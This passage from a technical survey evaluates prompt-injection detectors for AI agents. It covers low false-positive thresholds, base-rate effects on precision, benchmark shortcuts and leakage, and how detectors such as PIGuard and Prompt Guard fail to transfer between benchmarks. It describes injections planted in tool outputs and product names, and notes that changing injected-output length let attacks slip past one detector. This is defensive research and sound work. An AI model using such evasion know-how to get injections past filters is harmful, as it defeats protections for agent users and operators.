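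Carlini and colleagues object to measures that average over all examples. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy. They also tested a simple attack that guesses an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. The attack was 60% accurate on a balanced set, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of examples it was most confident about. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training examples.

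They recommend plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low false-positive rates, and optionally giving the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They prefer this to precision and recall because it doesn't depend on prevalence, which is often unknown. They note that designing for low false-positive rates was already typical in many areas of computer security. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes the focus on low false-positive rates as the convention in recent membership inference work, and treats the full AUROC as supplementary.

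*PromptShield* applied the same practice to injection detectors in 2025. It picks target false-positive rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%, then searches the ROC curve for a threshold that comes close to each. Its authors knew of no earlier proposal to deploy an injection detector this way. They set the thresholds on the test data, which they acknowledge was a mistake, since an operator will not have that data in advance. An operator has to choose the threshold using one sample of harmless texts and hope that future texts score similarly.

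Better-calibrated probabilities would not remove the need for this step. Akinrele and Gowda mention temperature scaling, which corrects neural networks that are too confident. For a two-class detector, it stretches or compresses the scores without changing their order. A score of 0.9 may then be closer to a 90% chance of an attack, but the detector still catches exactly as many attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

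### How many alerts are real

At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector with d = 3 catches 75% of attacks. Suppose it screens 100,000 texts and one in every 1,000 is an attack. It flags 75 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless texts, so only about 7% of its 1,074 alerts are real attacks.

The same counting works for any prevalence π. A share π × TPR of all texts are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are harmless texts that it flags. Precision is therefore

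Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, the same detector would have a precision of almost 99%. If 1% of the texts were attacks, its precision would be 43%, and if one in 10,000 were, it would be below 1%.

Precision can be easier to follow as a ratio of real alerts to false ones. That ratio is the ratio of attacks to harmless texts multiplied by TPR/FPR. Catching every attack instead of 75% would improve the ratio by only a third, whereas cutting the false-positive rate tenfold could improve it up to tenfold. The operator does not get the full tenfold gain, because a higher threshold also misses more attacks. With d = 3 and one attack per 1,000 texts, the trade-off looks like this:

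| FPR | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 harmless texts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 46 | 100 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 24 | 10 | 70% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring how rare something is when judging a positive test for it. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. He concluded that the limiting factor is a system's ability to suppress false alarms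 rather than to recognise intrusions.

Axelsson worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. In published tests, several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than he required. He admitted that his figures for how often intrusions happen were subjective.

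The argument applies most directly to an injection detector whose alerts go to a person. If only 7% of warnings are real, a user who has to approve each flagged email will probably start approving them without looking. When a filter blocks automatically, no one has to review its warnings, and its operator may accept low precision if wrongly blocking 1% of harmless texts does little damage. For such a filter, the false-positive rate is a better measure of that damage than precision.

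Prevalence also depends on where the detector runs. *PromptShield* distinguishes a detector run by one application from one run by a model provider across all its traffic. The provider's traffic includes ordinary chatbot conversations, which almost never contain injections because users have little reason to attack themselves. A detector with the same error rates would therefore have lower precision at the provider.

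### Errors over a whole task

False alarms add up over the tool outputs in a task, just as they do over the segments of a web page. If the filter's false-positive rate is 1% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block over 20 outputs is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

At a false-positive rate of 1% per output, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 outputs is 39%. To keep that chance down to 1% for a 20-output task, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per output. The detector with d = 3 would then catch 39% of attacks, compared with 75% at the 1% rate.

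The assumption that false alarms are independent is only a rough one. If they cluster in the same tasks, fewer tasks are affected. With 20 outputs per task and a 1% false-alarm rate for each output, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 1%, if all the false alarms fall in the same tasks, to 20%, if no task has more than one. Clustering can still be a problem, because the filter may keep blocking the same few users whose documents happen to resemble attacks.

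Missed attacks can add up as well. If an attacker plants three different injections and the filter has an independent 75% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Planting three copies of the same text would help the attacker little, since a detector that scores each text on its own would give them all the same score. A filter that stops the whole task at its first alert does better than one that drops the flagged text and carries on, provided it catches one injection before it misses another.

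### A test with rare attacks

Abbasi and colleagues (October 2026) also measured the precision of their session detectors at fixed thresholds. In their setting, an alert sends the finished session to an analyst, much as in Axelsson's example. Their attacker does not adapt to the detector.

The sessions come from AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Of the 825 harmless sessions in the main test pool, 600 are ordinary and 225 are "hard negatives", which are meant to be hard to tell from attacks. Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold at the score that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. They then measured the true- and false-positive rates on the test pool and used these rates to calculate what precision would be if 2% of sessions were attacks.

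| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% attacks | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 76.9% | 17.3% | 0.083 | 185 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 | 15 |

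The detector that uses behaviour and tool counts has an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 0.076, so an analyst would have to look at 12.2 false alerts for every real one. AlignmentCheck's own rule for raising alerts gave a precision of 0.073. Running AlignmentCheck on a different model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, lowered this to 0.054.

Part of the problem is the choice of threshold. A threshold set to catch 80% of attacks puts no limit on false alarms, and this detector raised false alarms on 19.2% of harmless sessions. With an AUROC of 0.879, the equal-width model predicts a true-positive rate of 78% at that false-positive rate, close to the measured 77.1%. If the model also held at a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would catch about a quarter of attacks, and about a third of its alerts would be real attacks. An operator could therefore get much higher precision from the same detector,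 but only by missing most attacks.

The word-frequency detector flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, but the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is still about 0.4%, which puts the lower limit on its precision at 0.771. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the detector's success to AgentDrift's templates, which give each category of session its own wording. The detector did little better than chance when they applied it to AgentDojo.

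Precision also depended on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector that used behaviour and tool counts flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. At 2% attacks, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The reported 0.076 is for a mix with 27% hard negatives, and nothing suggests that a real company's sessions would have the same mix. A precision figure therefore needs to be reported with both the share of attacks and the kinds of harmless sessions.

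Few published evaluations give enough information to work this out. Of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only four reported a threshold-free measure such as AUROC. The rest gave results at a single threshold or no numerical results. Only one of the eleven, for a detector called Praetor, tested adaptive attackers. The audit relied on targeted searches and may have missed relevant work. Attack shares of 16% to 86% make precision look far better than it would be in use. With the error rates in the table, the detector that uses behaviour and tool counts would have a precision of 43% if 16% of sessions were attacks and 96% if 86% were, but only 7.6% if one session in 50 were an attack.

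## What released filters catch at a 1% false-positive rate

In 2026, Liu measured how many attacks fifteen released detectors catch when their thresholds allow false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. The detectors range from classifiers published in 2023 to models designed in 2026 for the text that agents read. Liu chose most of them from the most-downloaded injection detectors on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and added two general-purpose language models as judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks on one benchmark, ranking first, but only 2.1% on another, ranking thirteenth.

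### Texts that are harmless by construction

A test at a 1% false-positive rate needs harmless texts with no mislabelled attacks among them, because even a few would raise the threshold. AgentDojo includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each user task. Liu ran these calls without a language model in an attack-free environment and recorded what the tools returned, which gave 339 clean outputs from 97 tasks.

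To produce injected outputs, Liu planted one of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks at every point where a task allows one and ran the same calls again. An output counted as injected if it differed from the same call's output in the clean run, and as harmless otherwise. Liu had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo wraps long lines in its outputs, so the search missed every output that contained one of the main attack templates. It labelled them all harmless, so correct detections would have looked like false alarms.

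The main AgentDojo set uses three attack templates. The second set comes from τ-bench, an agent benchmark that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu replayed its 675 tasks to get 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu took attack texts from InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, and added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This produced 584 injected outputs. The third set contains 1,200 harmless emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA, and 2,435 versions with BIPIA attacks reserved for testing.

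### The results

The first two numeric columns below show false alarms on clean AgentDojo outputs at each detector's default threshold. The last three show the true-positive rate at the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark.

| Detector | Clean outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
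| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
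| Qwen judge | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 would have stopped more than two thirds of attack-free AgentDojo tasks. When the threshold was raised until false alarms fell to 1%, it caught about two of the 432 attacks. Horizon-Labs flagged no clean AgentDojo output and caught the most attacks on both agent benchmarks, but missed most on BIPIA. Prompt Guard 2 86M caught 69.4% and 57.9% of attacks on the agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms, but only 10.4% on BIPIA.

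AUROC is a poor predictor of these differences. On the AgentDojo set, PIGuard had an AUROC of 0.83 and the Qwen judge 0.90. The equal-width bell curves would predict true-positive rates of about 16% and 30% at a 1% false-positive rate, but the measured rates were 2.1% and 57.4%. Even without attackers adapting, ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.82 on AgentDojo but 0.32 on BIPIA, where harmless texts scored higher than attacks in about two thirds of pairs.

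The AgentDojo rates are less precise than they look. Each attack template changed 144 of the 339 outputs and left 195 untouched, so the 585 harmless outputs in the main set are the same 195 counted three times. A 1% threshold therefore depends on the one or two harmless outputs that score highest. For the Llama judge, Liu gives a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2% and attributes its width to a few harmless outputs with high scores. That interval probably understates the uncertainty if the calculation treats the repeated outputs as separate texts. Uncertainty of this size could explain the gap between Wolf Defender and Prismor, but not the gap between 2.1% and 82.2%.

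### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs.

| Benchmarks compared | What is ranked | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and τ-bench | False-positive rate at default threshold | 0.67 | 0.001 |
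| AgentDojo and τ-bench | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| BIPIA and τ-bench | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| BIPIA and AgentDojo | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.67 means that the two agent benchmarks rank about five in six pairs of detectors in the same order by false alarms. A correlation of 0.28 means the same order for fewer than two pairs in three, and 0.01 means the same order for about half, as expected by chance. None of the correlations for detection is statistically significant. There are too few detectors to rule out a moderate relation, but a buyer who used one benchmark to pick the better of two detectors would often pick the one that does worse on another.

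A detector's false-alarm rate on one agent benchmark predicts its rate on others, but its rate on ordinary prose doesn't predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Operators therefore have to test a detector on tool outputs to estimate its false alarms.

Akinrele and Gowda tested ProtectAI v2 on other data and found similar instability. On a set that paired injections with harmless texts full of attack vocabulary, the filter caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. On a larger, more conventional set of injections, it caught 33.3% at the 5% rate, more than any model they had trained themselves.

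### The training data

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for benchmark texts. The data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, and also 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. It contains none of the attacks from the test half. Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is standard practice, but the same generator produced the attacks in both halves, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document. PIGuard detected 97.9% of attacks when Liu tested it on both halves together, little more than the 95.1% it detected on the test half alone.

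PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. This overlap did not help on τ-bench, where PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing these attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine.

Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five training sources that contain injections in documents or tool outputs and found no attack texts from any of the three benchmarks. Horizon-Labs still led both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs similar in form to its training inputs, whether or not it has seen the particular attacks.

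The evidence for this is only suggestive. Liu could audit only two of the fifteen detectors, the search found only exact copies, and the comparison within τ-bench rests on nine unfamiliar attacks. Sheltron also learned from agent inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo attacks, while Prismor learned from direct prompts and caught 72.2%. Liu attributes Prismor's result to AgentDojo's attack templates, which openly address the model, much as direct injections do, unlike the attacks in τ-bench's product names.

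The audit does explain why an earlier comparison favoured PIGuard. A 2025 Mozilla.ai blog post, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, reported that PIGuard flagged 96% of BIPIA's email attacks and 94% of its table attacks, and concluded that it was also permissive enough to let harmless prompts through. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset, WildGuardMix. The post gives no false-positive rate, but PIGuard's precision was 0.79 on the email test, which had 11,250 attacks and 11,248 harmless prompts. This implies about 2,900 false alarms, a false-positive rate of roughly 26%. On BIPIA's own harmless texts, some of which PIGuard had seen in training, Liu measured a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

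### The user's request and the attacker's goal

PIGuard gives the password confirmation in AgentDojo a high score partly because its input doesn't include the user's request for a new password. Sheltron can take the user's request as a separate input, though its documentation does not describe this use. Adding the request raised Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91, but its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Attacks outscored harmless outputs more often overall, but fewer attacks outscored the highest-scoring harmless outputs. Adding the request also raised the false-positive rate on clean τ-bench outputs from 4.4% to 69.7% at the default threshold. Liu suggests that inputs with a request attached may be unlike anything in Sheltron's training data.

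The two judges, which also received the user's request, caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks. The Llama model cannot have memorised AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before the benchmark's release. Both judges did worse than the best dedicated detectors, and using either one means running each tool output through a model with seven or eight billion parameters.

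What a detector catches also depends on what the attacker wants. BIPIA groups its attacks by goal, and most detectors did worst on the group that asks the model to do an unrelated but harmless job. PIGuard caught 93% of these and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, but no other detector caught more than 20%. The Qwen judge caught 61% of the attacks that plant active malicious code but 1% of those that change how the model answers the user's own question. Liu's prompt asked the judge about unrequested actions and tasks, and a broader question might catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. All of AgentDojo's attacks aim at actions, so a high score there is little evidence that a detector can catch attacks that only distort an answer.

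### Format and false alarms

AgentDojo writes tool outputs in YAML, a plain-text format that puts a label before each value. When Liu removed the labels and gave PIGuard only the values, its false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 73.1% to 74.3%. Removing tables, badges and links from the introductory pages of software projects similarly cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6%.

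Sheltron accepts a tag for the source of a text. Tagging τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. An operator can make such changes without retraining anything.

These formatting changes help much less at a low false-positive rate. With the labels removed, PIGuard's true-positive rate on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.0%, and ProtectAI v2's rose from 0.5% to 13.2%. Sheltron's fell from 30.3% to 20.1% with the more specific tag. Cleaner formatting lowers the scores of many ordinary outputs, but not necessarily those of the few highest-scoring ones, which set the 1% threshold.

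### Reasons to expect lower rates in use

Liu chose each 1% threshold on the test data, as *PromptShield* did, so the same threshold may raise more false alarms or catch fewer attacks on new texts. Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy synthetic records, while real web pages and program outputs are messier. Liu also chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench, and planting them in customer reviews might have favoured other detectors.

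The detection rates are also upper bounds, because all the attacks were static. Liu used Claude, an AI assistant, to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, and has published the scripts and scores so that others can check the results.

### What makers publish

Meta is unusual in publishing AUROC alongside recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Its figures are for English texts and come from the model's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. The table adds Liu's results and the recall expected if scores followed bell curves of equal width.

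| Model | Meta's AUROC | Predicted recall | Meta's recall | AgentDojo, by Liu | τ-bench, by Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 79% | 21.2% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 96% | 97.5% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 91% | 88.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% |

AUROC rose by 0.011 and recall more than quadrupled between the first version and the larger of the new ones. Meta attributes the jump to a change in training that penalises overconfidence on harmless prompts, so that texts resembling known attacks reliably get the highest scores. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), Meta's paper on the same models, gives the 86M model's AUROC as 0.98, probably because a digit was dropped.

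The private test set contains jailbreaks (direct attempts to override a model's rules) from datasets that Meta had not used in training. Chennabasappa and colleagues did not test competitors on it because they had chosen the texts to be unfamiliar to Prompt Guard. They also narrowed Prompt Guard 2 to detect only explicit override attempts. The first version was meant to detect any text that might divert a model, which caused too many false alarms when it had no information about what the user wanted. The narrower scope probably explains Prompt Guard 2's poor result on BIPIA, where many attacks read like ordinary requests.

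On AgentDojo, Meta reports that the 86M model prevented 81.2% of attacks at a threshold that reduced the agent's useful work by 3%, compared with 67.6% for Prompt Guard 1 and 22.2% for ProtectAI's detector. These figures count attacks against the whole system, so they are not true-positive rates, and Meta's recorded sessions used only one attack template. In another AgentDojo test, Chennabasappa and colleagues found that the 86M model cut the attack success rate by 57%, from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 47.0%.

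Mozilla.ai's documentation, *Prompt Guard*, gives independent figures for Prompt Guard 2 at its default threshold. It caught 97.3% of the attacks in a collection called Gandalf. It also flagged 3.2% of the harmless texts with attack vocabulary from the *InjecGuard* paper, while the first version had flagged almost all of them. On a dataset from the company deepset, however, its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was only 0.24. Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation advises developers to move to the new version, but the download page for the old one, *Prompt Guard 86M*, lists about 4.5 million downloads.

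OpenAI has published two sets of results for a check that asks a language model whether an agent's tool calls and their outputs fit the user's request. An early edition of *Prompt Injection Detection* reports results on 1,000 synthetic agent sessions, half of them attacks. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, had an AUROC of 0.993 and caught 98.6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. A later edition reports results on AgentDojo sessions and further synthetic attacks. GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC was almost the same, 0.987, but it caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while GPT-5 caught 58.5%.

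The recall of zero is due more to the test set than to the model. The later set has only 97 harmless sessions, so a 1% false-positive rate allows no false alarms, and recall drops to zero if a single harmless session gets the top score. OpenAI also reports a precision of 0.9986 at 95% recall, which implies about two false alarms given the 1,486 attacks. The same check therefore catches at least 95% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of around 2%.

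Other commercial vendors mostly publish detection rates at false-positive rates above 1%. NeuralTrust reports that its jailbreak detector has an AUROC of 0.991 and detects 92% of attacks at a 2.3% false-positive rate. The strictest of its three published settings still has a false-positive rate of 2.1%. NeuralTrust tested its indirect-injection detector on held-out parts of its own training data, the same arrangement that inflated PIGuard's score on BIPIA. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compare their company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with filters from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard caught 96.5% of attacks and harmful requests but also flagged 9.6% of harmless texts, the lowest false-positive rate of the four.

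Some published scores don't show the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging harmless texts. Lakera's *PINT Benchmark* tests products on 3,007 English inputs of both kinds, but it lists a single percentage for each product and no false-positive rates. Lakera's own filter scored 98.1%, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails 92.8% and ProtectAI v2 91.6%. An undated leaderboard from a rival vendor, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, does include false-positive rates. On that leaderboard, Bedrock caught 5.7% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts, Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught 27.9% and flagged 2.4%, and Google's Model Armor caught 10.7% and flagged 4.7%. GuardionAI's ModernGuard ranked first, catching 84.6% of attacks, but it flagged 16.3% of harmless texts, so a lower threshold may account for part of its lead.

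## What a score on fixed attacks measures

PIGuard did far better on BIPIA than on AgentDojo, but its training data included part of BIPIA, so its BIPIA score partly measures how well it learned that benchmark. Any test on fixed attacks carries this risk, because a detector learns whatever separates attacks from harmless texts in its training data, even if the difference has nothing to do with attacking a model.

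### Learning how a test set was made

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in one dataset but isn't part of what the detector should recognise. Test sets for injection detectors contain many shortcuts. Many use attacks built from a few templates, so a detector only has to recognise the templates. The harmless texts often come from a different source, so a detector can identify them by vocabulary, layout or typical length. If developers split the collection at random into training and test texts, both parts contain the same shortcuts, and a detector that learns them in training scores higher on the test. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test texts reaches the detector during training.

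Abbasi and colleagues found at least one of five fixed attack strings in 99.6% of the AgentDojo sessions where an attack succeeded and in none of the sessions without an attack. A rule that flags any session containing one of these strings has an AUROC of (1 + 0.996 − 0)/2 = 0.998. Their word-frequency detector, trained on AgentDojo, did no better than this text search, with an AUROC of 0.996. The strings also appear in 94.7% of the sessions where the attack failed, so the rule detects AgentDojo's attack text rather than whether the agent was hijacked.

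The word-frequency detector scored 0.996 on user tasks that were absent from its training data. However, the attacks were worded the same way in the training and test data, so keeping the tasks separate did not test whether the detector could recognize attacks worded differently.

In AgentDrift, each category of session has its own template wording, which a detector can use to identify attacked sessions. The word "2026" appears in 74.2% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but only 4.6% of the attacked ones. Removing all digits changed the word-frequency detector's AUROC by at most 0.001, because many other template words carry the same information. A developer who deletes one telltale word may therefore still have a test set that a detector can solve by counting words.

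Overlap between training and test data doesn't always inflate a score. In AgentDrift's standard split, 99.3% of test sessions share their invented user, company and date with a training session. When Abbasi and colleagues split the data again to remove this overlap, no detector's AUROC fell by a detectable amount. They contrast this with MCPShield, a study of attack detection in agents' tool calls, where the AUROC of a model using tool names fell from 0.898 to 0.640 when the training and test data shared no tasks. Developers have to re-split their data and test again to find out whether overlap is inflating their scores.

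### Changed data and attackers who respond

If a detector relies on shortcuts, its detection rate can fall for two reasons. The data may change without anyone intending to defeat the detector, as when a company connects its agent to new tools, or an attacker may look for texts that the detector scores low.

The two failures need different remedies. Retraining on the new data may fix a failure caused by a change of data, but an attacker can adapt again after the retraining. A change of data also affects harmless texts, so the false-positive rate may change as well as the detection rate.

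The same shortcut can make a detector fail both on a new dataset and against an adaptive attacker. Abbasi and colleagues' behaviour-only detector gave the most weight to the average length of the tool outputs, because attacked sessions in AgentDrift tend to have short ones. In AgentDojo, attacked sessions have slightly longer outputs than harmless ones, so the cue fails there even without an adaptive attacker. An attacker can also control the length directly, since the injected text is part of a tool output. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the length of the injected outputs in AgentDrift, the detector based on behaviour and tool counts caught 3.3% of attacked sessions, down from 77.1%. They did not check whether the altered injections would still have worked on an agent, so the test shows how fragile the score is but is not a complete attack.

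### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Six of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included no test on a second benchmark or source. To see what such a test reveals, they trained five detectors on AgentDrift and applied them to 2,294 hijacked and 392 attack-free AgentDojo sessions. As a control, they trained the same kinds of detector on some AgentDojo user tasks and tested them on others. The step-embedding detector in the table converts each step of a session, including its text, into a numerical vector and scores the sequence of vectors.

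| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on the other benchmark, although the word-frequency and step-embedding detectors had AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 on AgentDrift's own test sessions. At the threshold set during training, the detector using behaviour and tool counts flagged 22.4% of attack-free sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones.

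Readers need the right-hand column to interpret the middle one. A detector that did badly even after training on AgentDojo might have features too weak for the task. Weak features partly explain the behaviour-only detector's results, and Abbasi and colleagues count only the last three detectors in the table as clear failures of transfer.

AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, had an AUROC on AgentDojo of 0.930 when running on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It never reads the tool outputs, so it can't learn the wording of the injected text. Abbasi and colleagues take this as a sign that the other detectors failed because they were trained on a single benchmark, not because the task is impossible. The result may overstate AlignmentCheck's performance, since Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark. Its alerts were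 also unreliable despite the high AUROC. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of the alerts raised by AlignmentCheck's own rule would be real attacks with Llama, and 32.0% with Claude.

The experiment can't show which difference between the benchmarks caused the failure. AgentDrift is synthetic, while the AgentDojo sessions are recordings of real models. The attacks were also built differently, the label "attacked" means something different in each benchmark, and only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift.

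### Unfamiliar tools

To isolate the effect of new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names in AgentDrift's test sessions and changed nothing else. With every name visible, the neural network that reads the sequence of tools had an AUROC of 0.936, and the behaviour-only detector, which ignores names, had 0.830. With every name hidden, the network's AUROC fell to 0.674, well below the behaviour-only detector's. The network's false-positive rate at the training threshold rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

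The ranking of the detectors changed well before all the tool names were hidden. The detector that adds tool counts to behaviour led the behaviour-only one by 0.049 when all the tools were familiar, but the two were level once about half of the tool calls involved a hidden name. A company that picked the best detector on a standard test could therefore end up with the worst one after replacing its tools.

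The network has an input reserved for unknown tools, but no training session used it, so the network never learned a meaningful value for it. Abbasi and colleagues retrained the network with a random fifth of the tool names replaced by this input. With every name hidden, the retrained network had an AUROC of 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%. It performed as well as before on familiar tools, with an AUROC of 0.943. The original failure involved no attacker, and this small change to the training fixed most of it.

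### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect of shared sources across a much larger collection of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Of these prompts, 47% are malicious, including direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and indirect injections. The detectors are linear probes on a language model's internal signals.

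The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. It divides the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been the test set. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. Fomin instead trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. He merged one very small dataset with a similar one, which left 17 rounds.

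| Language model read by the probe | AUROC, five-fold cross-validation | AUROC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four probes look equally good on the usual test, but their AUROCs differ by up to 0.09 on data from a new source. Part of the drop in AUROC on new sources may be an artefact of pooling. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and Fomin computes a single AUROC from all the scores together, so a probe whose scores are generally higher or lower than the others' reduces the pooled AUROC even if it ranks its own dataset well.

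Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the same signals in Llama, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Single-class datasets explain only part of the gap between the two tests, which was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that mix the two classes.

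The averages combine very different results. On one mixed dataset, the Llama probe's accuracy was 94.5% when training included prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it did not. On another, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's injections without training on any of them, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A developer could not have predicted either result from cross-validation.

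It is less clear that shortcuts cause the gap. Fomin examined the 50 most influential features of a related probe and classed 14 as shortcuts, because their weight fell by more than half or changed sign when he left one of the datasets out of training. Deleting all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. He does not claim that shortcuts explain the gap. He also tested seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data. The best improved accuracy by 0.7 points, and the worst reduced it by 1.75.

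The held-out scores may even be slightly too high. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them harmless, so a probe could have trained on copies of some test prompts. He also stresses that the method measures how well a detector handles new data, not how well it withstands an attacker trying to evade it.

### False alarms and disguises

A changed source can cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests for both but leaves out adaptive attackers by design.

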